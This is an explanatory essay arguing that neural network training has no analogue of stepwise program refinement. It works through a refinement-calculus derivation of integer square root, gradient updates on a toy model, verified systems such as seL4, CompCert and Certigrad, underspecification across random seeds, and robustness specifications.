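# Why neural network training has no analogue of stepwise refinement

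## What stepwise refinement is, and what training does

Stepwise refinement is a method of writing computer programs. The programmer begins with a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for each permitted input, and turns it into runnable code through a series of small steps. At each step the programmer proves that the new version still meets every requirement the previous version met. Together, these proofs show that the final code meets the original specification. Computer scientists call a program developed this way correct by construction.

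Neural networks, such as those behind chatbots and image recognisers, are made differently. They consist mostly of numbers, often billions of them, and a computer searches for values that make the network do well on examples. In 2017 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named such programs Software 2.0. The search produces a long series of intermediate versions, each slightly different from the last, which superficially resembles a chain of refinements.

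### From testing to proof

Stepwise refinement took shape around 1970. *Program Development by Stepwise Refinement* (Wirth 1978, reprinted from 1971) treats programming as a sequence of design decisions about how to split tasks into subtasks and data into data structures. The programmer first writes a program whose instructions are too high-level for any computer to run, then repeatedly breaks them into smaller ones until the machine can run them all.

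Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, made the case for adding proof to this. His *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) describes a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can try only a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of awkward cases. Testing can therefore reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. Showing that requires looking inside the mechanism and reasoning from its structure.

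This problem gets worse as programs grow. If each component of a program has probability *p* of being correct, a program with *N* components is correct with probability about *p*ᴺ. A program with a thousand components, each 99.9 percent likely to be correct, has about a 37 percent chance of being correct.

Dijkstra used mathematical induction to reason about loops. The programmer finds a relation between the variables that holds before the loop starts and shows that each pass preserves it. This relation, called an invariant, then holds however many times the loop runs. Dijkstra admitted that the full proof for even a simple loop was so long that it infuriated him, and that nobody could write a program of any size while proving every loop from scratch. Programmers therefore needed a stock of steps that someone had already proved sound.

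### The refinement calculus

Ralph-Johan Back, in a doctoral thesis of 1978, turned the informal method into a calculus by allowing specifications to stand inside programs. A group at Oxford extended the idea, and Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, credit Back with the first version. In their notation a specification has three parts:

*w* : [*pre*, *post*]

The precondition *pre* describes the states in which the program may start, the postcondition *post* describes the states in which it must finish, and the frame *w* lists the variables it may change. So *y* : [*x* ≥ 0, *y*² = *x*] means "if *x* is not negative, set *y* to a square root of *x* and change nothing else". If *x* = 4, the program may set *y* to 2 or −2. If *x* = −1, it may do anything, including run forever.

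In *Programming from Specifications*, Morgan compares a specification to a contract that the client relies on when using the program and the programmer relies on when building it. One program refines another if the client could accept it in place of the other without ever having grounds for complaint. His everyday examples include replacing a splash-proof watch with one that is water-resistant at depth, and replacing a piece of software with one that needs less memory.

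The exact definition uses a device of Dijkstra's, the weakest precondition. For a program *P* and a condition *R*, wp(*P*, *R*) describes exactly those starting states from which *P* is certain to stop with *R* true. If *P* is the instruction *x* := *x* − 1 and *R* is *x* ≥ 0, the weakest precondition is *x* ≥ 1. Then *P* is refined by *Q*, written *P* ⊑ *Q*, when

for every condition *R*, wp(*P*, *R*) implies wp(*Q*, *R*).

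Program *Q* refines program *P* if, from the same starting states, *Q* is guaranteed to achieve whatever *P* is guaranteed to achieve. In an example from Morgan and colleagues, *P* may halve *x* if 2 divides it, and may divide *x* by 3 if 3 divides it. *Q* halves *x* if it is even and otherwise divides it by 3, dropping any remainder. From *x* = 6, *P* may produce 3 or 2, while *Q* always produces 3. From *x* = 7, *P* guarantees nothing, while *Q* stops with 2. *Q* makes a choice that *P* leaves open and handles inputs on which *P* might fail. *Q* therefore refines *P*, but *P* does not refine *Q*.

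To avoid checking every possible *R* at every step, programmers use laws that have been proved once from the definition. Each law permits a replacement if a side condition holds. A programmer may weaken a precondition, which makes the program work in more situations, if the old precondition implies the new one. A programmer may strengthen a postcondition, which leaves fewer acceptable results, if the old precondition and the new postcondition together imply the old postcondition. The side condition is called the proof obligation, and the programmer must prove it before accepting the step.

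Stepwise refinement works as a method because ⊑ is transitive and monotonic. Transitivity means that if *P* ⊑ *Q* and *Q* ⊑ *S*, then *P* ⊑ *S*, which follows from the definition because implication is transitive. A programmer can therefore chain steps, and Butler (1996) points out in a tutorial on the calculus that a large step can always be broken into several smaller ones. Monotonicity means that if a large program contains *P*, and *P* ⊑ *Q*, then replacing *P* with *Q* refines the large program. Morgan and colleagues prove this for sequences, conditionals and loops. Eric Hehner teaches it with a single conditional, where the programmer solves the "then" and "else" branches separately and both solutions fit back into the whole. Without monotonicity, the programmer would have to re-examine the entire program after every local change.

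The calculus also lets a programmer strengthen a specification until no program could meet it. The extreme case is [*true*, *false*], which requires the program to stop in an impossible state. Morgan and colleagues call this a miracle. It refines every specification, so the step is formally valid, but no executable code refines it. A programmer who makes this mistake therefore gets stuck rather than ending up with wrong code.

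### An integer square root, step by step

The smallest example that shows all of this is the integer square root. For a whole number *n* ≥ 0, find the largest whole number *r* whose square does not exceed *n*:

*r* : [*n* ≥ 0, *r*² ≤ *n* < (*r* + 1)²]

The derivation below follows the one that Morgan and colleagues work out, with shorter names for the variables. All variables hold integers.

The difficulty is that the postcondition pins *r* from both sides at once. So the first step introduces a second variable *q* to carry the upper bound, and asks for

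0 ≤ *r*, *r*² ≤ *n* < *q*², and *q* = *r* + 1.

This strengthens the postcondition, so we must show that the new one implies the old one. Replacing *q* with *r* + 1 in the middle part gives the old postcondition.

Next, split the work in two. The condition *q* = *r* + 1 is the hard part, so leave it until last and first establish everything else. Call the following relation *Inv*:

0 ≤ *r* < *q* and *r*² ≤ *n* < *q*².

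The first half of the program must establish *Inv* from *n* ≥ 0. The second half must start from *Inv* and finish with *Inv* and *q* = *r* + 1. The law for sequences permits this split because *Inv* is both the postcondition of the first half and the precondition of the second.

For the first half, we choose *r* := 0 and *q* := *n* + 1. We must show that *Inv* holds for these values whenever *n* ≥ 0. The conditions 0 ≤ 0 < *n* + 1 and 0² ≤ *n* follow directly from *n* ≥ 0. For the upper bound, (*n* + 1)² = *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is at least 2*n* + 1 and therefore greater than *n*.

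If a programmer picks the more obvious *q* := *n*, the obligation becomes *n* < *n*², which is false for 0 and 1. The finished program would work for every larger *n*, so a tester who tried 10, 50 and 1,000 would find nothing wrong. But it would return 0 for *n* = 1 and never stop for *n* = 0. The programmer discovers both cases when the proof fails, before any code exists.

The second half becomes a loop that runs as long as *r* + 1 ≠ *q*. The law for loops requires a body that preserves *Inv* and decreases a whole-number quantity, the variant, on each pass without taking it below zero. Here the variant can be the gap *q* − *r*. Since a non-negative whole number cannot decrease forever, the loop must stop, and when it does, *q* = *r* + 1 and *Inv* both hold, as the specification of the second half requires. The law has no side condition, so a bad choice of invariant or variant shows up later,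 when the programmer finds that no code meets the specification of the body.

The loop body introduces a third variable *m* and sets *m* := (*r* + *q*) div 2, where div drops the remainder. We have to prove that *r* < *m* < *q*. Inside the loop, *r* < *q* and *r* + 1 ≠ *q*, so *q* is at least *r* + 2. Then *r* + *q* is at least 2*r* + 2, so *m* is at least *r* + 1. Likewise, *r* + *q* is at most 2*q* − 2, so *m* is at most *q* − 1.

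Either *m*² ≤ *n* or *m*² > *n*, and one obligation remains for each case. If *m*² ≤ *n*, set *r* := *m*. *Inv* then requires 0 ≤ *m* < *q* and *m*² ≤ *n* < *q*², all of which is already known, and the gap shrinks because *m* > *r*. If *m*² > *n*, set *q* := *m*. *Inv* then requires 0 ≤ *r* < *m* and *r* ² ≤ *n* < *m*², which is also known, and the gap shrinks because *m* < *q*. Nothing abstract remains, and the program reads:

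```
r, q := 0, n + 1
while r + 1 ≠ q do
    m := (r + q) div 2
    if m² ≤ n then r := m else q := m
```

For *n* = 10 it runs as follows.

| Pass | *r* | *q* | *m* | *m*² | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11 | 5 | 25 | *q* := 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 | *r* := 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 | *r* := 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 16 | *q* := 4 |
| end | 3 | 4 | | | stop |

The answer is 3, and indeed 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The run illustrates the program but adds nothing to the case for its correctness, which the obligations had already settled for 10 and for every other *n*. (They settle it for ideal integers. A machine whose integers have a largest value needs a further obligation, that *m*² and *r* + *q* never exceed it.)

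Software can now check most of this. *pyeb* (Cataño, 2025) describes a tool that reads a development written in Python and generates the obligations: that the starting values satisfy the invariant, that each action preserves it, that the variant decreases, and that each concrete action agrees with the abstract action it replaces. The automatic theorem prover Z3 then tries to prove them. One test case develops the integer square root through three successive versions in 121 lines of Python.

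### Line 14 and seL4

Industrial engineers have applied stepwise refinement to programs much larger than this four-line example, most famously with the B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial developed in the 1980s. A B developer writes abstract models, refines them in stages down to a restricted language close to ordinary code, and proves the obligations that a tool generates along the way. A translator then converts the final model into a conventional programming language.

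Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which runs without drivers, was the first big success. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) presented it as a success to other specialists in formal methods about a year after the line opened in October 1998. *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Lecomte, 2007) reports more than 110,000 lines of B models, from which the tools generated 86,000 lines of Ada code. It also reports that after the proofs were complete, nobody found a bug in functional validation, integration, on-site tests or nearly nine years of service, and that the safety-critical software was still at version 1.0 in 2007. Lecomte's company, ClearSy, sells B development, so he has an interest in praising it, but an unchanged version number is a fairly concrete claim.

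The same company's other projects give some idea of how the work grows with size. For a controller of platform doors on line 13, Lecomte reports 3,500 lines of B and about 1,000 proof obligations. The prover handled 90 percent of them automatically, and an engineer finished the rest in two days. CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms of the future* lists 256,653 lines of B and 62,056 proofs for the automatic pilots of the shuttle at Roissy airport. That project is more than seventy times larger, but both have roughly one proof obligation for every four lines of B. Two projects are a small sample, but a similar ratio at both sizes is what one would expect if parts can go through the method separately.

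The door controller also shows the limits of such a proof. The B models assumed that the sensors behaved normally, and a separate team worked out how often rain, dirt or interference might disturb them. The engineers had no certified translator from B to the industrial controller's language, so they relied on ordinary testing for that last step.

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code refines an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, by way of an intermediate specification that gives the data structures and algorithms in detail. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof runs to about 200,000 lines of input for a proof assistant, a program that checks every inference mechanically. It took about 20 person-years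 in all, of which 11 went into the proof of this particular kernel and the rest into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about 2.2. The team took the C compiler, the assembly code and the hardware on trust.

The seL4 team wrote a prototype in a high-level language, rewrote it in C by hand, and proved the refinement between finished levels, whereas the engineers of line 14 derived their code from the specification by refinement laws. So a refinement proof can come after the code, though this one took about five person-years for each person-year of programming. The proof still requires code with a structure that people designed and can explain, since each piece of the argument concerns a function, a data structure or an invariant that someone had in mind.

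### How training produces a network

A neural network is a long calculation that takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. A simple layer multiplies its inputs by certain numbers, adds up the products, adds another number, and replaces any negative result with zero. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are called weights, or parameters. People choose the architecture, meaning the number, size and kind of layers, and training then sets the weights.

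The loss measures how badly the network is doing. For a network that predicts a quantity, the loss on one example is often the square of the error. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the word that came next. That loss is 0.01 if the model gave the word a probability of 99 percent and 4.6 if it gave 1 percent. Training lowers the average loss over a large collection of examples.

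It does so by many small changes. The computer takes a batch, a random handful of examples, and runs the network on it. Then it works out the gradient, which records for each weight how fast the average loss on the batch would rise if that weight rose slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation finds all these rates together by working backwards from the output, at a cost not much greater than that of running the network. Finally the computer moves every weight a little way against its rate:

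new weight = old weight − (learning rate) × (gradient for that weight)

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each change to the weights. One change to all the weights is called a gradient update, and a large training run may consist of hundreds of thousands of them. From time to time the computer saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, so that engineers can resume after a crash or compare earlier and later versions.

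A model with only two weights, *w* and *b*, can illustrate the arithmetic on the square-root problem. Given *n*, it answers *w* × *n* + *b*. This is a straight line, much simpler than a serious network, but its updates work in the same way. The batch has three examples, the numbers 1, 4 and 9, whose roots are 1, 2 and 3. Both weights start at zero, so the model answers 0 to everything. The squared errors are 1, 4 and 9, and the loss is their average, 4.67.

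The gradient for *w* is twice the average of error times input. The errors are −1, −2 and −3 and the inputs are 1, 4 and 9, so the products average −12 and the gradient is −24. The gradient for *b* is twice the average error, or −4. With a learning rate of 0.01, *w* becomes 0.24 and *b* becomes 0.04. The model now outputs 0.28, 1.00 and 2.20, and the loss has dropped to 0.72. A second update lowers it to 0.28. If the updates continue, the weights settle near *w* = 0.245 and *b* = 0.857, the best straight-line fit. The outputs are then 1.10, 1.84 and 3.06, which round to 1, 2 and 3.

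The trained model gets all three examples right. It also gets 10 right, since its answer of 3.31 rounds to 3. But for 3 it answers 1.59, which rounds to 2 instead of 1, and for 16 it answers 4.78, which rounds to 5 instead of 4. For 0 it answers 0.86, which rounds to 1, although the untrained model, with both parameters at zero, got that input right. Training is therefore not refinement, because a refinement step cannot lose a correct answer.

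A bigger network trained on more examples would do far better than a straight line, and might be right on every number anyone tried. But the training procedure doesn't refer to the condition *r*² ≤ *n* < (*r* + 1)² or to any *n* outside the examples. Each update uses only the loss on its batch.

### What a developer would need

The square root, Métro and kernel examples indicate what developing a network by refinement would require.

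Stepwise refinement starts with a specification, and writing one can take the most effort even for ordinary software. A post to a mailing list on system safety, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, reports that a later B project, the train control of New York's Canarsie line, took 28 person-months to formalise the requirements, 9 to refine them to code and 9 for the proofs that needed a human. The figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with what specialists say about their own work. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) count knowing which properties to specify among the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods. When they formalised 14 requirements for an aircraft engine controller, written in English by an industrial partner, they ended up with 42. Engineers can at least state the purpose of an engine controller, but it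 is harder to say what the precondition and postcondition of "recognise a pedestrian" would be.

Stepwise refinement also requires an order between versions, so that "this one is at least as good as that one" has an exact meaning and carries over from step to step. In the refinement calculus this order is ⊑, and it fails to hold if there is even one starting state from which the new version doesn't do what the old one guaranteed. Checkpoints can be ordered by loss, but loss is an average, so a later checkpoint can have a lower loss and still do worse on some inputs.

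Each step also needs its own proof obligation, small enough for a person or a prover to discharge. Every obligation in the square-root derivation took a line or two of school algebra because each step introduced only one design decision. A gradient update, by contrast, computes a change to every weight in the network.

Large developments depend on parts that combine. The programmer who chose *m* only had to know that it must lie between *r* and *q*, and could have given that task to a colleague who knew nothing about square roots. A network also has parts, its layers and their units, but nobody wrote specifications for them.

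Last, the proofs must still hold after later changes, since software is usually revised after its first release. If someone replaces the midpoint in the square-root program with *m* := *r* + 1, the program becomes slower, but only one obligation needs a new proof (it holds, since *q* is at least *r* + 2). Morgan and colleagues therefore urge developers to keep the whole derivation as well as the finished code, because they need a record of which decisions depended on what to make corrections reliably. A training run also leaves a record, consisting of its data, settings and checkpoints. An engineer can often use this record to repeat the run, but not to find a reason for the value of any one weight.

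## Writing the specification: what data, loss and architecture say

A developer who wants to refine a specification into a network has to write the specification first. In practice, people give a training run a dataset, a loss and an architecture. Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* proposes treating the dataset and the architecture as source code. An ordinary programmer writes explicit instructions that pick out one program, whereas a Software 2.0 programmer sets a goal, such as matching a collection of input-output pairs or winning at Go, and writes a rough skeleton of a network, which defines a set of programs to search. Training searches that set and fills in the weights. In Karpathy's phrase, it "compiles the dataset into the binary", by analogy with the file of machine instructions that an ordinary compiler produces.

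This describes daily practice well. Most people on such a team collect, clean and label data, while a few maintain the training code. When the network fails on a rare case, the team adds labelled examples of that case and trains again. Karpathy also admitted that the finished networks work but "it's very hard to tell how". He expected that in many applications people would have to choose between a 90 percent accurate model they understand and a 99 percent accurate one they don't.

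The architecture settles some things for every input. A typical network performs the same number of operations and uses the same amount of memory whatever it receives, so, as Karpathy points out, it can hardly fall into an unintended infinite loop. A network of this kind could not fail like the square-root program that began with *q* := *n* and never stopped for *n* = 0. But it can be guaranteed to answer and still answer wrongly. The loss scores each answer, which ranks networks from worse to better but doesn't specify how good a network must be to be acceptable. The right answers have to come from the dataset.

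### What a compiler theorem for training would need

If a dataset is source code, it ought to determine what the compiled program may do. CompCert's *Context and motivations* sets out how this works for a verified compiler, one that comes with a proof of its own correctness. CompCert translates programs in the language C into assembly code, and its developers used the proof assistant Coq to prove this theorem:

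If the compiler produces code *C* from a source program *S* without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of *C* is one of the possible observable behaviours of *S*.

Observable behaviour covers whether the program stops, whether it stops normally, and everything it reads from or writes to the outside world, but not running time or memory use. The compiler may refuse to translate a program. C leaves open the order in which a machine evaluates some expressions, so one source program can have several legitimate behaviours, and the compiler may choose among them. The compiled code may have fewer possible behaviours than the source but no new ones, much as in a refinement step. If every behaviour of the source meets a specification, the compiled code therefore meets it too.

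The proof is itself a chain. The developers proved a preservation theorem for each of the compiler's 13 passes and composed the theorems. Within a pass, they could reason along the structure of the program. For example, to show that the compiler handles *a* + *b* correctly, they could assume that it handles *a* and *b* correctly and then prove the addition step. About 90 percent of the compiler's algorithms had such proofs at the time of writing, with assembling and linking among the exceptions. Even so, a team that fed random C programs to many compilers spent about six years of processor time looking for wrong code from CompCert and found none, though every other compiler it tested produced some.

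The corresponding theorem for training would be: for every dataset *D*, if training on *D* produces a network *N*, then the behaviour of *N* is one of the behaviours that *D* permits. C has a formal semantics, a mathematical relation between programs and their possible behaviours. A dataset has no such semantics, so we have to choose which behaviours it permits before the theorem has a definite meaning.

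Suppose *D* permits every function that gives the listed outputs on the listed inputs. The three examples that trained the straight-line model, with inputs 1, 4 and 9, then amount to this specification:

*r* : [*n* ∈ {1, 4, 9}, *r* ≥ 0 and *r*² = *n*]

The precondition covers three numbers, so the program may do anything on other inputs. The integer square root program meets this specification, and so does a program that stores the answers 1, 2 and 3 and crashes on everything else. The trained straight line also meets it once we round its outputs, despite its mistakes on other numbers. A theorem that a program meets this specification would be true of all three, so it would give users no assurance about other inputs. For large training runs, the theorem would also usually be false, because large datasets contain wrong and contradictory labels and training stops with some loss remaining.

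*D* could instead be read as a sample, permitting any function that does well on average on fresh examples from the same source. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) mentions work in Coq that gives formal guarantees of how well a trained network will generalise to new data. But such a guarantee covers only average performance, so the network may still be wrong on any particular input, and the guarantee no longer applies when the source of the examples changes.

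Engineers would like *D* to stand for the function its collectors had in mind, but that function appears nowhere in *D*, so the theorem would have nothing to compare the network with. A dataset also lacks the structure that made the CompCert proof possible. It is a flat list of examples, with nothing like *a* + *b* whose meaning a prover could build from the meanings of *a* and *b*.

### A trainer with a proof

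A more modest aim is to prove that the training program does its arithmetic correctly. Selsam, Liang and Dill used the proof assistant Lean to do this for their system Certigrad in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017). Bugs in training code are hard to notice because many other things can spoil a network, and engineers tend to blame those first.

Their warm-up example shows how the proof catches a bug. The function log(1 + *e*ˣ) is a smoothed version of the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a programmer enters 1/(1 + *e*ˣ) as its slope. Lean reduces the claim of correctness to the equation

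1/(1 + *e*ˣ) = *e*ˣ/(1 + *e*ˣ)

which nobody can prove, because it holds only at *x* = 0. The right-hand side is the correct slope, so the failed proof also supplies the repair. A programmer who tested the code only at zero would have got ½ from both formulas and moved on.

Certigrad handles calculations in which some steps draw random numbers, so a single run of backpropagation gives only an estimate of the gradient. The main theorem is that the estimates are right on average. For a calculation *g* with weights *θ* and random values *X*,

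E[ bprop(*g*, *θ*, *X*) ] = ∇ E[ cost(*g*, *X*) ]

where E is the average over the random draws, bprop is the program's output, cost is the loss, and ∇ is the true mathematical gradient with respect to *θ*. The theorem needs preconditions, for instance that the gradients and integrals involved exist, and Selsam and colleagues discovered several of these only when the proof got stuck. They developed the program in two stages, first a simple slow version that they proved correct, then a fast one that they proved equivalent to the first. This is stepwise refinement of the classical kind, and it exposed two errors in the fast version.

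The proof applies to real numbers, but the running program uses rounded ones and relies on Eigen, an unverified library, for matrix arithmetic. When Selsam and colleagues used the system to train a small network on images of handwritten digits, the loss still fell at the same rate as in TensorFlow, though each pass through the data took 7 percent longer.

The trainer has a specification, a proof and a short refinement chain, while the network it trains has none of these. The theorem holds for all weights that meet the preconditions, which normally include the random weights at the start of training as well as the final ones, so it cannot be used to tell a trained network from an untrained one. If someone swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the dataset, the theorem still holds, and the network learns to call cats dogs. The straight line that got the root of 3 wrong also had correct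 gradients. Selsam and colleagues list causes of bad behaviour that have nothing to do with implementation errors, such as noisy data, a poor choice of model and a search that fails to find good weights.

### One dataset, many networks

Even with a large dataset and a correct trainer, the outcome depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and often the order of the examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different networks that do about equally well on test examples held out from the same source as the training data.

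Underspecification differs from a more familiar problem, in which the data favour the wrong rule. In one dataset of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they thought cancerous, so a network had to use the ink to get the best score. Every network trained on such data should show the same fault. With underspecification, the data do not favour one rule over another, so two networks from the same procedure may have different faults.

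An epidemic model gives the simplest case. Let *β* be the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in the outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, and data from those weeks determine only this difference. Setting *D* = 2 and *β* = 0.6 gives a rate of 0.1 per day, and so does setting *D* = 20 and *β* = 0.15, so both fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 1.5 percent of the population will be infected at the peak with the first setting and about 30 percent with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of *D*.

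They then looked for the same effect in networks of practical size. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on damaged ones.

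Two of the copies also gave different answers on 16 percent of the ordinary test photographs and on 51 percent of ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Part of that increase is unsurprising, since networks with 26 percent accuracy on ObjectNet can be wrong in many ways. But the 16 percent disagreement on ordinary photographs is not visible in the copies' accuracies, which differ by only a fraction of a point.

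Larger models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. D'Amour and colleagues took a much bigger classifier, trained on a large image collection, and finished its training on ImageNet 30 times. Pairs of the resulting models disagreed on only 6.4 percent of ordinary photographs, but their accuracy still varied about twenty times as much on photographs with altered contrast as on clean ones. In another test, ten networks for detecting eye disease differed only in their random starting weights for the last stage of training. Two of them were similarly confident in their diagnoses on images from the four camera types in the training data, but their confidence clearly differed on a fifth type. A third test used 100 versions of a model that decides which noun a pronoun refers to. All had accuracies between 96.0 and 96.5 percent, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations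 and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

These networks date from 2020 or before, and later work on language models found milder effects. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and found training highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outliers. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing only the starting weights or the data order left models with recognisably different output, but that the difference shrank as training went on. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far apart the predictions of differently seeded models were. The predictions converged early, diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. This second convergence was faster in larger models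 and never happened in the smaller ones.

I don't think this refutes the 2020 results. D'Amour and colleagues would also expect models to agree on average on ordinary text, and the differences they found appeared on unusual inputs. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that predictions of rare words converged less reliably than predictions of common ones. Models with similar outputs can also differ internally. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), copies of a 14-million-weight model trained from different seeds followed much the same course in learning to resolve ambiguous words, but the components that mattered most for the task were in different layers.

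Perfect agreement between seeds would not show that the data had determined the behaviour either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models wrote programs from incomplete task descriptions. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, ten attempts at the same incomplete task were equivalent to one another for between 50 and 73 percent of such tasks, depending on the setting. In those cases, the programs all followed one reading of a description that allowed several. The incomplete descriptions were prompts, not training data, but the same reasoning applies to training. If a hundred seeds lead to the same behaviour, the training procedure reliably favours that behaviour, but it may still not be the right one.

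A specification can leave choices open without being defective. It may accept either square root of a number, for example, and CompCert may pick any evaluation order that C allows. In both cases the client has agreed in advance to every permitted outcome. A clinic that ordered the eye-disease network has made no such agreement, and would care a great deal which of the ten networks it received.

### A requirement that examples cannot state

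Some requirements cover infinitely many inputs, and a formula can express them where a list of examples can't. The best-known one for networks is robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output. Cordeiro and colleagues write it as follows. A network *f* is robust around an input *a* if

for every *x*, ‖*a* − *x*‖ ≤ *ε* implies ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*x*)‖ ≤ *δ*

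where ‖·‖ measures distance and *ε* and *δ* are small constants. Researchers took up the property after Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to a photograph too small for a person to see could alter the verdict of highly accurate classifiers.

The important words are "for every *x*". If each pixel in a 28 by 28 picture can take just two values, its original brightness and one slightly higher, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures. That number has 237 digits, and nearly all of those pictures are missing from any dataset. Dijkstra's multiplier had only 2⁵⁴ cases. People add some altered pictures to the training data, but they can never add them all.

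The straight-line model's output rises by 0.245 for each unit of *n*, so changing the input by at most *ε* changes the output by at most 0.245*ε*. The model is therefore robust around every input with *δ* = 0.245*ε*. This proof uses the weights and no examples. Robustness is a weak guarantee, though, because the model still gets many roots wrong.

Specifying robustness still depends on the dataset. The formula defines robustness around a given input *a*, and ideally we would require it around every input the network will meet. Nobody has a precise definition of that set for photographs, so verifiers usually require robustness in a small region around each training example. The choice of *ε* matters too, since a large enough region around a picture of a 3 contains pictures of an 8. The formula fits on one line here but takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the standard format for stating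 such properties to automatic verifiers, because the format has no notation for a whole picture.

### Do learned components have specifications?

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that learned components have no meaningful specification in the traditional sense. They compare software that computes taxes with software that captions photographs. A tax return is right or wrong, and we would not accept a program that got it right for only 98 percent of users. People disagree about which captions are good, and developers use machine learning because they have no rule to write down. Even where each answer is clearly right or wrong, nobody expects a learned model to be right every time, so engineers judge it by how well it fits the problem.

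They concede, though, that ordinary software mostly has informal specifications or none, although its programmers could in principle write one on demand. They also concede that a learned component can still have some exact requirements, such as a fairness rule.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, accept that a specification for a learned component may be impossible to write, at least where the task resembles a Turing test, and suggest writing one for the whole system instead. For instance, it is easy to require that a moving car keep a minimum distance from every object, without mentioning the component that recognises pedestrians. To test the component itself, they would accept a "likely specification" that software infers from examples of the component's behaviour.

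The proposal is sensible, but the difficulty returns when someone tries to prove the requirement. A car can keep its distance only from objects that it detects, so the proof will need an assumption about detection, just as the proof of the platform-door controller on line 13 assumed that the sensors behaved normally. Seshia and colleagues want systems to rely on assumptions that the systems can check while running, which helps if the car can detect that its view is poor. It helps less when the recogniser misses a pedestrian and nothing else in the car detects the mistake.

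In some systems, however, the whole-system requirement does turn into an exact requirement on the network. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, gives the example of a car following another that drives at constant speed. A network reads the gap *p* and the closing speed *v* and sets the braking. If the car can brake at a rate *B*, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*B*) to match the speed of the car in front; at a closing speed of 10 metres per second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres. So we require of the network that

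whenever *p* > *v*²/(2*B*), it brakes at rate *B* or harder

and from this we can prove that the cars never collide. The example is a toy, as Komendantskaya acknowledges, since a real driver would not brake with a kilometre to spare. But the requirement is pointwise, it has a precondition and a postcondition, and a verifier can check it against the trained weights.

Cordeiro and colleagues conclude more broadly that people have to state properties whether they write a program or train one, because no amount of data conveys a requirement like robustness. They use the word "properties" and reserve "specification" for what one can write in a sufficiently general language. Their position is compatible with that of Kästner and colleagues. Nobody in this dispute claims to have a full specification for a caption writer or denies that some exact requirements exist. They disagree about how much one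 can build on partial specifications, which depends on the task.

| Task | What a developer can state exactly | What remains for examples or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Integer square root | The whole requirement | Nothing |
| Braking behind another car | When to brake and how hard, to avoid a collision | A comfortable ride |
| Replacing a network with a smaller copy | How close the copy's outputs must stay to the original's | Whether the original was right |
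| Advice to pilots about an approaching aircraft | Nine properties, for instance never to advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and closing | The best advice in all other situations |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Stability under small changes | What the objects look like |
| Writing captions | A maximum length, some limits on unfairness | What makes a caption good |

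The pilot's adviser is a real benchmark called ACAS Xu, with five measurements as inputs and five possible pieces of advice as outputs. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote the nine properties. ACAS Xu is the oldest standard test for network verifiers, partly, I suspect, because it is one of the few applications for which anyone could specify so much of the desired behavior.

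Refining a partial specification can produce a program that satisfies it but is useless. A classifier that labels every photograph "dog" is robust for any choice of *ε* and *δ*. An adviser that always recommends a strong left turn never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is dead ahead. Developers can easily write down such a network and prove that it has the property in question. Only the loss, averaged over the examples in the dataset, penalizes it.

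## Taking a step: gradient updates and refinement steps compared

Once a developer has a specification, even a partial one like the nine ACAS Xu properties, they can start taking steps. A refinement step narrows a description that many programs would satisfy, whereas a gradient update takes a network that already gives one definite answer to every input and replaces it with another such network.

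### Narrowing a description

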